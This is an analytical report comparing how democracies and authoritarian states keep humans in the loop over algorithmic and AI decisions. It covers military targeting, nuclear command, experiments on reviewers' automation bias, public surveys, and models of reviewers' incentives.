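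Legislatures are the main outside check in democracies. The U.S. Congress controls the Pentagon's budget, can question officials under oath, and requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Much of this happens in private, so voters have to trust the committees to ask the right questions.

Courts seldom intervene. In 2017 an American appeals court refused to examine a drone strike in Yemen that had killed two relatives of the man who sued, because it considered the strike a matter for the president and Congress. One of its judges, Janice Rogers Brown, agreed with the result but scathingly criticized congressional oversight as weak. Israel's Supreme Court, by contrast, ruled in 2006 that the army must judge each targeted killing on its own facts, with reliable information about the target, and that an independent investigation must follow. That standard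 is hard to reconcile with the officers' account of Lavender, but a court can apply it only to strikes that someone brings before it.

China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The commission exists as both a party body and a state body under the same name. The constitution makes its chairman responsible to the national legislature, but unlike the Supreme People's Court, the commission does not present an annual work report there. Chinese courts do not hear administrative lawsuits over acts of state in defence.

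Chinese commanders do face consequences. By January 2026, investigators had removed or begun to investigate five of the six officers who joined the Central Military Commission alongside Xi in 2022. The published accusations concern corruption and disloyalty, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has been held accountable for a weapon that selected the wrong target. An officer in such a system has good reason to follow the approved procedure exactly, even if it requires trusting the machine.

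### When the supplier sets a limit

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, tried to impose its own limits. Its Pentagon contract ruled out certain uses. On 9 January Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days.

In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical for national defence.

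The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but it rejected a contractor's right to decide. It said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.

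OpenAI, a competitor, reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The wording it published allows all lawful uses but bars the military from using its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The most relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each target. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood at the time, so a later, looser directive would not change what the Pentagon may do with its models. Even so, OpenAI accepted the limit the Pentagon had set for itself, whereas Anthropic wanted one the Pentagon had not chosen.

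Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. Neither court had to decide how much human control a weapon needs, because the cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier.

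The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about legitimacy, because voters did not choose Anthropic's managers. An army also cannot easily plan operations around each software supplier's policies. But a company is normally free to decide what it sells, and Anthropic asked for power only over weapons that would run on its own model. The stronger, practical objection to relying on companies for oversight is that a supplier may see little of what happens on a classified network, and the customer can go to a competitor, as the Pentagon did within hours.

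The dispute shows a difference between political systems. Anthropic criticised the defence secretary in public and won an initial ruling against him. A Chinese company would find it very hard to do either, since Chinese law requires organisations to support intelligence work and the party leads the courts.

### Nuclear weapons: a sentence both presidents accepted

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's published account contained the same point. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, but China had not done so before.

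The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. AI could still interpret satellite images, estimate whether an attack is under way, or recommend a response. A president who has ten minutes to decide, and whose only information comes from software, is in the loop but may have little basis for judgment. Automation bias, which surveys have also measured in national security decisions, would be most dangerous here.

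On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system wrongly reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar did not confirm these. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook. Petrov was an officer in a one-party state, and he overrode the machine because he had a second source of evidence and some understanding of the machine's weaknesses. Neither the Lima statement nor the type of government guarantees that future officers will have both.

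American law goes slightly further than the statement. In its defence act for 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This also covers the steps after a decision but, like the statement, omits the analysis that precedes it.

The United States and China have added little in public since. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese account listed AI among several promising areas for cooperation but did not mention nuclear weapons in that context. Later that autumn, more than a hundred states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The US vote shows that the United States would rather make its own promise of human control than have the General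 Assembly write it. Nuclear powers often oppose resolutions about their arsenals, so the votes do not show that either country wants machines to launch missiles.

### Secrecy and promises nobody can check

Secrecy makes democracies and authoritarian states more alike in military matters than in welfare or lending. In both, the overseer usually works inside the military hierarchy, the records are classified, and people on target lists are not told in advance. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems. Affected people can do almost equally little in either kind of state.

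The remaining difference between democratic and authoritarian states is how much becomes public afterwards. Israeli officers described Lavender to Israeli journalists, who published their account during the war. The Pentagon's directive is public, so Human Rights Watch can criticise its wording and senators can try to turn it into law. China publishes diplomatic papers on autonomous weapons, but no comparable procedure for approving them. However, publicity has so far led to few known consequences for anyone involved with Lavender, so disclosure is not the same as accountability.

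No state can reliably verify another's promise to keep weapons under human control. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, let American and Russian inspectors count missiles and warheads at each other's bases. But an inspector looking at a drone cannot tell whether it will wait for a person's approval, and an engineer can remove the approval step with a software update after the inspector leaves. To check properly, a state would need the source code, the logs and assurance that the same software is running in combat. Turkey has stated on record that nothing in the experts' text should require it to share source code or training data.

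Weaker checks are possible. At the September meeting in Geneva, the United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the laws of war to these weapons, and India made a similar suggestion. Such exchanges could reveal whether a government has a procedure. Armies could also store tamper-proof records of who approved each strike and how long the decision took, and open them to an investigator after a suspected mistake. Those records would have settled the argument about the twenty seconds, which is one reason an army might not want to hand them over.

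## Experiments and surveys on human reviewers in different countries

Armies keep their approval records secret, and benefits offices and courts often do not know which of their decisions were wrong. Researchers can instead give people invented cases, with software advice that is sometimes wrong or biased, and record how they respond. In these experiments, reviewers miss many of the software's errors and add some of their own. Surveys also suggest that people do not always prefer decisions that involve a human, although answers from China are hard to interpret.

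### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the kind of review that the AI Act relies on (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for work, and decided how much money to return to a lender, which stood in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

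In the summer of 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. About a third had no advice, a third had advice from the fair software, and a third had advice from the generic software. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

The generic software favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants could see this bias because the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also told them that relying on the generic version might lead them to discriminate, but they were just as likely to follow it as the fair one.

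The professionals did not follow either version closely. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that when the software graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

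But even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans, but with the generic software they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair software removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with the software as without it, so neither they nor the software corrected the other's bias.

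In interviews afterwards, thirteen participants said their role was to represent their employer's point of view, and they were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

The experiment used simple software and small payments, and other hiring studies have found quite different results. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) had 528 people screen CVs with simulated AI advice that favoured candidates of a particular race. Without biased advice, they chose equally qualified candidates of different races at similar rates. With strongly biased advice, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90 per cent of the time. By contrast, in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who worked with AI produced the fairest lists of candidates by gender. A reviewer's effect on bias therefore seems to depend a lot on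 the task and on how the advice is presented.

### Advice that confirms what the reviewer thinks

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to find out whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert. Participants had to decide about teachers' contracts. They received a prediction of how well each teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

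In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. The second, with 904 people, confirmed this and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it happened whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

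The third experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Its 1,345 participants, all civil servants, did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. If so, public exposure of one failure may improve reviews elsewhere, at least for a while. But the civil servants may also have been more careful in a survey than they would be with a full caseload.

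Police officers also prefer advice they agree with. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch officers a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. The officers followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. This can protect people from a bad recommendation if the officer's intuition is sound, but it also means that a fair system will do little to correct a prejudiced officer.

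Chinese officials may behave similarly. In an experiment, 322 emergency officials in China were much more willing to adopt an AI recommendation if its reasoning matched their own. The experiment did not test whether they could tell good advice from bad.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

The best-known experiment on people in both democracies and authoritarian states used a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own.

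How often people changed their answer after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. With other factors held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience changed their answer 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people overconfident in it. However, these figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so a higher rate is not always worse.

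Self-confidence also affected how often participants changed their answers. Those who got every practice question right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got them all wrong. A reviewer who cannot do the task has little reason to trust her own answer over the machine's, which is a problem if long reliance on software erodes her skills.

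The study provides limited evidence about differences between political systems. Its samples in China and Russia included only city dwellers. Horowitz and Kahn also adjusted for differences between countries instead of reporting each country's results, so readers cannot tell whether a Russian and a Swede with the same knowledge of AI would react alike. The participants were members of the public who did not have to answer to a commander.

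### Cadets and the case for training

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

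| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer that the AI suggested, share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, adjusted for age, skill and other factors | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were about half as likely to follow wrong advice. They also paid more attention to evidence about the adviser's quality, switching nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret the second row as algorithm aversion, which the cadets' training had apparently not reduced. That row may exaggerate the problem, because it covers about as many rounds as one would expect if it included people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

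Training is a plausible explanation for the cadets' better results, because West Point teaches all its students about AI and military decisions. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training, because the cadets were also all American, had chosen a military career and took the test three years after the public did. They also got 77 per cent of practice answers correct, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The researchers adjusted for this gap but acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference.

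Even good training and expertise do not fully protect reviewers from being misled by AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is a concern for London's police now that almost all their alerts are correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

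### Officials with something to gain or lose

These experiments suggest that some limits on human review apply in all political systems. People find it hard to judge advice on a task they cannot do well themselves, and they tend to accept advice that fits their prejudices. No evidence suggests that Chinese reviewers are naturally worse at this than Dutch ones, although far more of the evidence comes from democracies.

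Most of the experiments leave out the reviewer's position in an organisation. A banker in the Commission's experiment might lose a few euros by choosing badly, whereas an official in Xinjiang who cleared a flagged person could lose her job or her freedom. To measure the effect of such incentives, researchers would have to vary who checks a reviewer's overrides and what happens to her afterwards. They might tell half the caseworkers in a study that a manager will examine every override, and the other half that an independent auditor will examine every approval. Governments that punish overrides are unlikely to allow such an experiment.

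A few studies test incentives closer to those officials really face. In *Digital Technology, Meritocracy and Rent-seeking, Experiment in China*, Bu, Chen and Miao asked roughly 2,000 Chinese civil servants to choose between two fire warning systems. One sent its data automatically. The other let an official decide whether to upload the data, which gave that official a chance to demand a bribe for withholding it.

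Before choosing, some civil servants answered a question about how many competitors they had beaten in the entrance exam. Popular posts can attract more than 1,000 candidates per place, according to the trial's registration (Chen, 2025). Some also answered a question about recent pay cuts. Those reminded of both put about 7 per cent more money into the system that needed an official. The researchers conclude that corruption is a decisive motive for officials to support digital projects. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a hypothetical choice, especially as members of the public responded much as the civil servants did. Still, the experiment is a reminder that a person in the loop can also use that position for private gain.

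AI may also make officials feel less responsible. Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced perceived discretion, diminished felt accountability, and ineffective gender representation*, presented 399 people with scenarios about officials who deal directly with the public. Help from AI reduced the discretion and accountability that the officials perceived.

In an experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) found that participants blamed officials less for an error when AI had made the decision or helped to make it. This may give officials some reason to follow the software, much as Kentucky judges could blame a risk score. But a Chinese official's career depends mostly on superiors, and the experiment did not measure whether superiors would also assign less blame.

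An organisation can also build over-reliance into its rules. Kahn and colleagues point out that training will not help if procedures require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. They think the early reports that Israeli reviewers had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the army's use of the system reflected the confidence level its commanders accepted. The intelligence officers' accounts contradict this. If Kahn and colleagues are right, better reviewers would not have solved the problem, because the commanders had set the standard too low.

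### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that such rules may do harm if people cannot provide the oversight required, because they give agencies and the public a false sense of security. An agency can defend a flawed or controversial tool by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. When the tool causes harm, its supplier and the agency's leaders can blame the front-line worker who failed to catch the mistake, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

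Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine and approve the plan before the agency adopts the tool. This would move the burden of proof from the caseworker to the agency. Green does not conclude that agencies should let software decide alone.

The Commission's experiment supports Green's claim about people's abilities, because professionals did not prevent discrimination even when they knew the software could cause it. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, likewise concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination. Laboratory experiments do not test whether the rules make flawed tools more acceptable, which is a political question. The best evidence on that question comes from real cases, such as agencies and companies that can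 escape stricter duties by claiming that a human reviews the output.

### Testing the person and the system together

One reply to Green is that most organisations have never tried to design review properly. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions a company can ask about its hiring software, such as whether more than one person oversees each case, whether overseers can correct errors outside a few predefined exceptions, and how the system records overrides. It also mentions "frictional" AI, which is designed to make users slow down and think, and software that hands some decisions to a person.

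Gaudeul and colleagues recommend guidelines on when to override the software, a way for reviewers to give their reasons, data for reviewers on their own performance, and regular checks of the final decisions for bias. These measures address reviewers' bias as well as the software's. A bank that tests only its software would not discover that its loan officers override it mainly for applicants of their own nationality.

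Agencies could also publish how often reviewers override the software, but that figure is difficult to interpret alone. If caseworkers lift 3 per cent of fraud flags, the software may be excellent, or the caseworkers may be approving flags without checking them. The agency could find out by mixing in a hundred flags it knows to be wrong and counting how many the caseworkers catch. If they catch five rather than eighty, they are not really reviewing the flags. Airports do something similar by projecting fake images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training also include cases known to be wrong.

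A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used much weaker AI than today's, so human reviewers probably now make the average decision less accurate in more tasks.

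Reviewers would still have some use. A loan officer can hear new evidence, such as proof that an applicant has paid a bill, and give the applicant someone to argue with. But an agency that keeps reviewers for these reasons should not also present them as a safeguard against errors they cannot detect.

### Whether people prefer a human decision

Governments may require human review because people want it, even where it does not improve decisions. In an online experiment with 572 people, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) compared decisions by EU politicians, by AI alone, and by politicians and AI together. Respondents tended to consider decisions by AI alone illegitimate. They rated joint decisions as highly as those by politicians alone for procedure and results, but lower for citizens' participation.

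A survey experiment in China found the opposite preference. Respondents were less likely to call a decision reasonable if a human official took part than if it was fully automated. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for trust in local and central government. Women, ethnic minorities and people with rural household registration were especially likely to consider the automated version more legitimate. Members of the Communist Party were more favourable to human involvement.

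A likely explanation is that people judge a human reviewer by how they expect that person to treat them. Someone with good connections may hope that an official will make an exception for them, while a migrant from the countryside may fear that the official will hold their origins against them. In another experiment, outside China, racial minorities preferred an official from a minority to AI, but had no clear preference between AI and an official from another group.

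Surveys that compare countries find larger differences. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked people in eleven countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. About half of the Europeans and 75 per cent of the Chinese respondents supported the idea, while 60 per cent of the Americans opposed it. The question probably measures frustration with politicians as much as trust in AI. It also means something different in China, where voters do not elect the national legislature directly.

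In 2019, Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel surveyed 6,633 internet users about facial recognition, a technology that people had already encountered. In China, 67 per cent accepted it, compared with 50 per cent in Britain, 48 per cent in the United States and 38 per cent in Germany. The 12-point gap between Britain and Germany shows that opinion also varies a lot among democracies.

### How to read support in China

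Some Chinese respondents may hide their views because they fear that the authorities could identify them. Researchers try to measure this with list experiments, in which people can express a sensitive opinion without revealing who holds it. People in one randomly chosen group see, for example, three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same three plus "I support the Communist Party". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 per cent of people support the party. If 90 per cent say they do when asked directly, this suggests that about 30 per cent are hiding their opinion.

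Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) used list experiments in China and estimated that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that more than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did so in list experiments. They consider the list estimates an upper limit, because some people may not trust the list to protect them.

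List experiments can also produce estimates that are too low. Timothy Frye and colleagues used them to study support for Vladimir Putin between 2020 and 2022, and their estimates were 10 to 20 points below those of ordinary polls. But test questions suggested that the lists themselves lowered the estimates, perhaps because people count carelessly when given longer lists. Some of the gap in China could have the same cause.

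Subtracting 25 points from the 67 per cent who accept facial recognition in China would be a mistake, because the list experiments asked about the regime rather than facial recognition. People may feel freer to criticise a camera at the entrance to their housing estate than the Communist Party, although a question about police cameras may feel almost as risky as one about the party. Online surveys also reach few of the people who have most to fear from these systems, such as Uyghurs in rural Xinjiang.

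Self-censorship is less of a problem when researchers compare randomly assigned versions of a question, because respondents in each group face similar pressure. So the finding that Chinese respondents prefer automated decisions is somewhat more reliable than the 67 per cent figure. Fear of criticising officials would probably also push answers towards the human version, which was less popular.

Survey answers also depend on what people know. Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao (2022) told some Chinese respondents that the authorities can use social credit systems, which reward and punish people for their conduct, as a tool of repression. This significantly reduced support for the systems. Censorship may therefore raise approval of surveillance even when respondents answer honestly.

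## Whether the mechanism is the same, and to whom the overseer answers

The table applies the five questions about overseers to twelve arrangements, as the law or the available evidence describes them.

| Case | Who can stop it | What they see | What they risk | Who reviews them | What the affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal in the EU | A reviewer with the power to approve the loan | The score and the applicant's evidence | Up to the bank; no specific protection for overriding | Data protection authority, courts | Demand a review and an explanation, complain, sue |
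| US federal benefits | Agency staff | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency | Inspectors general, Congress, courts | Appeal "when appropriate", sue over due process |
| Chinese living allowance | The local office, perhaps with software it cannot change | A database match | Discipline by superiors | County government, party bodies, party-led courts | Ask for reasons, seek reconsideration, sue |
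| Loan refusal in Vietnam, from 2027 | Someone able to intervene | Not specified | Not specified | Science ministry, party-led courts | Claim compensation for proven damage |
| Loan refusal in Kazakhstan | Owners, possessors and users | Not specified | Not specified | A central executive body | Ask for an explanation, if she counts as a "user" |
| Sentencing in Jiangsu | The judge | The case file and a predicted sentence | Having to justify a departure to court leaders | Court leaders, a higher court | Appeal |
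| Sentencing in Wisconsin | The judge | The case file and a score with secret weights | Reversal, or losing an election | A higher court, voters | Dispute the score, appeal |
| Xinjiang, 2017–2019 | The official who questions the person | The reason for the alert and the person's answer | Possibly her own freedom, if she clears someone | Party and police superiors | Nothing formal |
| Moscow metro | The officer at the station | A face match and the person's identity | Trouble for ignoring her own force's request | Superiors, Russian courts | Sue in Russia |
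| London facial recognition | The officer on the street | A face match and the person's documents | Blame for a missed suspect or a bad stop | Superiors, regulators, courts, the press | Complain, sue, go to the press |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The official with the file | A high score without reasons | Pressure to recover money | Courts, ombudsman, parliament | Go to court, though the highest court backed the authority until 2019 |
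| Lavender | The officer who authorises the strike | A name and a score | Pressure for more targets | Mainly military superiors | Nothing beforehand |

The columns on power, information and risk do not separate democracies from authoritarian states. A Dutch official handling a file marked as suspicious knew less about why it was suspicious than an official in Xinjiang, whose app showed the meter readings. The last two columns separate the two groups better, although Lavender is closer to Xinjiang than to London in both.

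### One procedure, two thresholds

These cases can be read as showing that human oversight is the same mechanism everywhere and only the authority behind it differs. Baum and Laux's definitions support this reading. Whether someone is in the loop depends on what would happen without her contribution, and the definition makes no reference to courts, parties or elections, so an officer checking an alert in Kashgar and one in Croydon can both be in the loop.

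People in the same position may still form their judgements differently. Baum and Laux call an arrangement "complementary" if the person could in principle reach the same judgement without the system, and "hybrid" if her judgement depends on how the system represents the world. One of their examples is a hospital doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from years of working with warning software. She can override an alert, but she is no longer a fully independent check on it. Similarly, an official who has learned from a police platform that a disused phone is suspicious may question a family carefully and still judge them by the software's standards.

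The purpose of the review can differ too. Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (2026) finds it unclear what the overseer is supposed to achieve. Researchers have proposed that oversight should improve performance, respect human agency and make clear who is responsible, but these benefits are hard to demonstrate. Several American states, including Maryland and Texas, now require human review of public-sector AI. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* welcomes these frameworks but warns that policymakers may confuse "human presence with human judgment".

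Incentives are a more serious problem for the claim that only the authority differs. Suppose a reviewer cares only about what a mistake will cost her personally, and an alert has a probability *p* of being right. If she confirms it, she is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and a wrongful confirmation costs her *W*. If she dismisses it, she misses a real threat with probability *p*, which costs her *M*. Confirming is the cheaper choice when

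(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *M*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

The numbers in this example are invented. If missing a threat and wrongly confirming an alert are equally bad for the overseer, she confirms alerts that are more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If missing a threat is nine times as bad for her, she confirms any alert that is more than 10 per cent likely to be right.

Now give her 1,000 alerts: 100 with a 5 per cent chance of being right, 100 with a 15 per cent chance, and so on up to 95 per cent. On average, the results would be:

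| Reviewer's costs | Alerts confirmed | Confirmed wrongly | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* equal to *W* | 500 | 125 | 125 |
| *M* nine times *W* | 900 | 405 | 5 |

The reviewer has the same screen, training and formal power to say no in both rows, but more than three times as many innocent people suffer in the second. Whoever can punish or protect the reviewer therefore affects what the procedure does, and it is an understatement to say that "only the authority differs".

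If a reviewer faces no penalty for wrongful confirmations, her threshold for confirming falls to zero. She has no selfish reason to open the file, because only proof of innocence would change her answer. Rubber-stamping can therefore be a rational response to her incentives rather than a sign of laziness or too much trust in the machine. Xinjiang in 2017 was probably close to this extreme.

The formula does not establish which threshold is right. Responding to an alarm that is probably false makes sense at a nuclear plant, because an unnecessary shutdown does much less harm than a meltdown. A low threshold is much harder to defend when the response is to detain someone. Outside accountability does not always raise the threshold, as the pressure on elected judges shows. The formula also does not account for some people's willingness to make personal sacrifices to do what they think is right.

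An organisation can change the consequences its overseers face even if the political system stays the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reviewing decisions that agree with the software as well as those that override it. If a manager reviews only the overrides, a caseworker who wrongly agrees with the software is unlikely to hear about the mistake.

### When review is only state control

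On a stricter view, review without an independent forum is state control, not oversight. China's approach to AI abroad gives this view some support. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that China's international proposals put sovereignty and state control first, give little attention to non-governmental groups and make no commitments on freedom of expression or access to information. Just Security describes civil society in authoritarian countries as having "extremely limited capability" to hold governments accountable.

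The strict view goes too far as a definition. Bovens counts a superior as a forum, and the possibility of consequences makes the relationship one of accountability, even if the superior never imposes any. A Vietnamese health official who inspects a surgical robot can be a real overseer. Her superiors, like the patients, want the robot to operate safely.

The strict view is much stronger where the state wants the outcome that harms the person being judged. The party committee in Xinjiang wanted more detentions, so its supervision of officials could not protect the people the officials flagged. An independent forum is most valuable in such cases because it can treat a wrongful detention as a failure when the officials' superiors do not.

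Commercial AI in China often falls between these two situations. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, find that the state usually holds only minority stakes in private AI companies. It influences them through board seats and special shares, and local governments steer them more with subsidies than orders. The companies also help shape the rules, so "control by the state" is too simple a description. But a government that invests in a company, regulates it and buys its products has reasons to overlook the company's mistakes as well as to correct them.

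Anyone who takes the strict view also has to apply it to democracies. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares how legislative oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia oversee cyber weapons that act without human approval of each attack. It finds that the laws giving these bodies access to secrets often withhold particular ongoing operations from them. At most one of the six could lawfully receive a report today on such a weapon's deployment, and China has no comparable body.

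Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify such a body within 72 hours of authorising a deployment. The body could then question the technical staff in private, because a false written summary is easy to produce, but several people will struggle to keep a false story consistent under questioning. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this in classified oversight. An autonomous attack could also be over within 72 hours, so the body would often be judging a decision it could no longer stop. Still, the government would have to explain itself to people outside the chain of command, which no legislature has yet required before such a weapon acted.

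### Practices and regime types in six systems

A third position is that what developers and officials do matters more than the type of regime. The main evidence is *From Democracies to Autocracies*, in which Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez compare six systems: Britain's facial recognition vans, Amsterdam's Smart Check, Israel's Lavender, the Xinjiang platform, Moscow's Sfera, and a network of cameras that read car number plates, run by the American company Flock Safety in more than 6,000 cities.

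The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state. They used procurement notices, technical audits, testimony, leaked screenshots and press investigations, most of which they examined in July and August 2025. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ significantly between regimes. They then sorted these features under six characteristics of authoritarian rule, drawn from earlier research:

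| Characteristic | Meaning | Where they found features that enable it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive monopolises force and other means of compulsion | All except Smart Check |
| Accountability erosion | Someone removes or weakens oversight | Flock, British vans, Lavender, Sfera |
| Symbolic safeguards | Checks exist but nobody really enforces them | Flock, Lavender |
| Information control | Those in power monopolise or manipulate information, including through surveillance | Xinjiang platform, Sfera |
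| Anticipatory repression | Coercion or intimidation before people act | Xinjiang platform, Sfera |
| Boundary control | Political or social categories exclude particular groups | Xinjiang platform, Lavender, Smart Check |

Both systems with symbolic safeguards come from countries with competitive elections. American police have to record why they search Flock's database, but investigations found that they often enter reasons too vague for an audit to reveal much. For Lavender, the study relies on the officers' account of twenty-second checks rather than the army's account. In both cases the safeguard helped justify the system but did little to restrain it.

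The researchers found little information about safeguards in China or Russia, and a safeguard has to exist before it can be symbolic, so it would be wrong to conclude that safeguards in those countries are more genuine. Governments that have to persuade courts and voters may also have more reason to create safeguards for show.

Sania and colleagues conclude that the features do not consistently match regime type. But Bernard notes that information control and anticipatory repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards were a greater concern in the American and Israeli ones. This suggests that regime type may affect what officials use a system for, even if the technical features are similar. By 2022, for instance, Moscow police had used Sfera to detain 141 residents over protests.

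The study also recorded whether a feature was present, but not how much harm it did. It lists both Smart Check and the Xinjiang platform under boundary control, the first because of the bias in its tests and the second because it targeted Uyghurs for detention. Smart Check is the only one of the six that officials have formally dismantled.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left for later work those that restrain them, such as independent courts, a free press and competitive elections. The study therefore cannot establish that regime type matters less than practice. The sample is also small and consists of controversial systems with enough public information in English, and the researchers warn against generalising widely from it.

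Practices spread between democratic and authoritarian states. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that governments as different as Myanmar's junta and Indonesia's elected leaders are interested in Chinese surveillance technology. They argue that the danger is greatest in countries that are becoming more authoritarian, because a government can now buy parts of a system that took China decades to build. Such a country may buy the technology before its regime changes, so a democratic government that installs a system also has to consider who might inherit it.

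### Who watches the overseers

If reviewers respond to incentives, someone has to oversee them too. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) draws on the idea from democratic theory that people can reasonably trust an institution if its designers assumed that officials might be incompetent or badly motivated. Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, such as the caseworker whose judgement shapes the decision, from second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, who can only correct it afterwards. Both may lack competence or have the wrong incentives.

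Laux proposes six principles, mainly for public institutions in the EU. The last column gives an assessment of whether a party-state could adopt them without creating any institution the party does not control.

| Principle | What it requires | Possible without independent institutions? |
|---|---|---|
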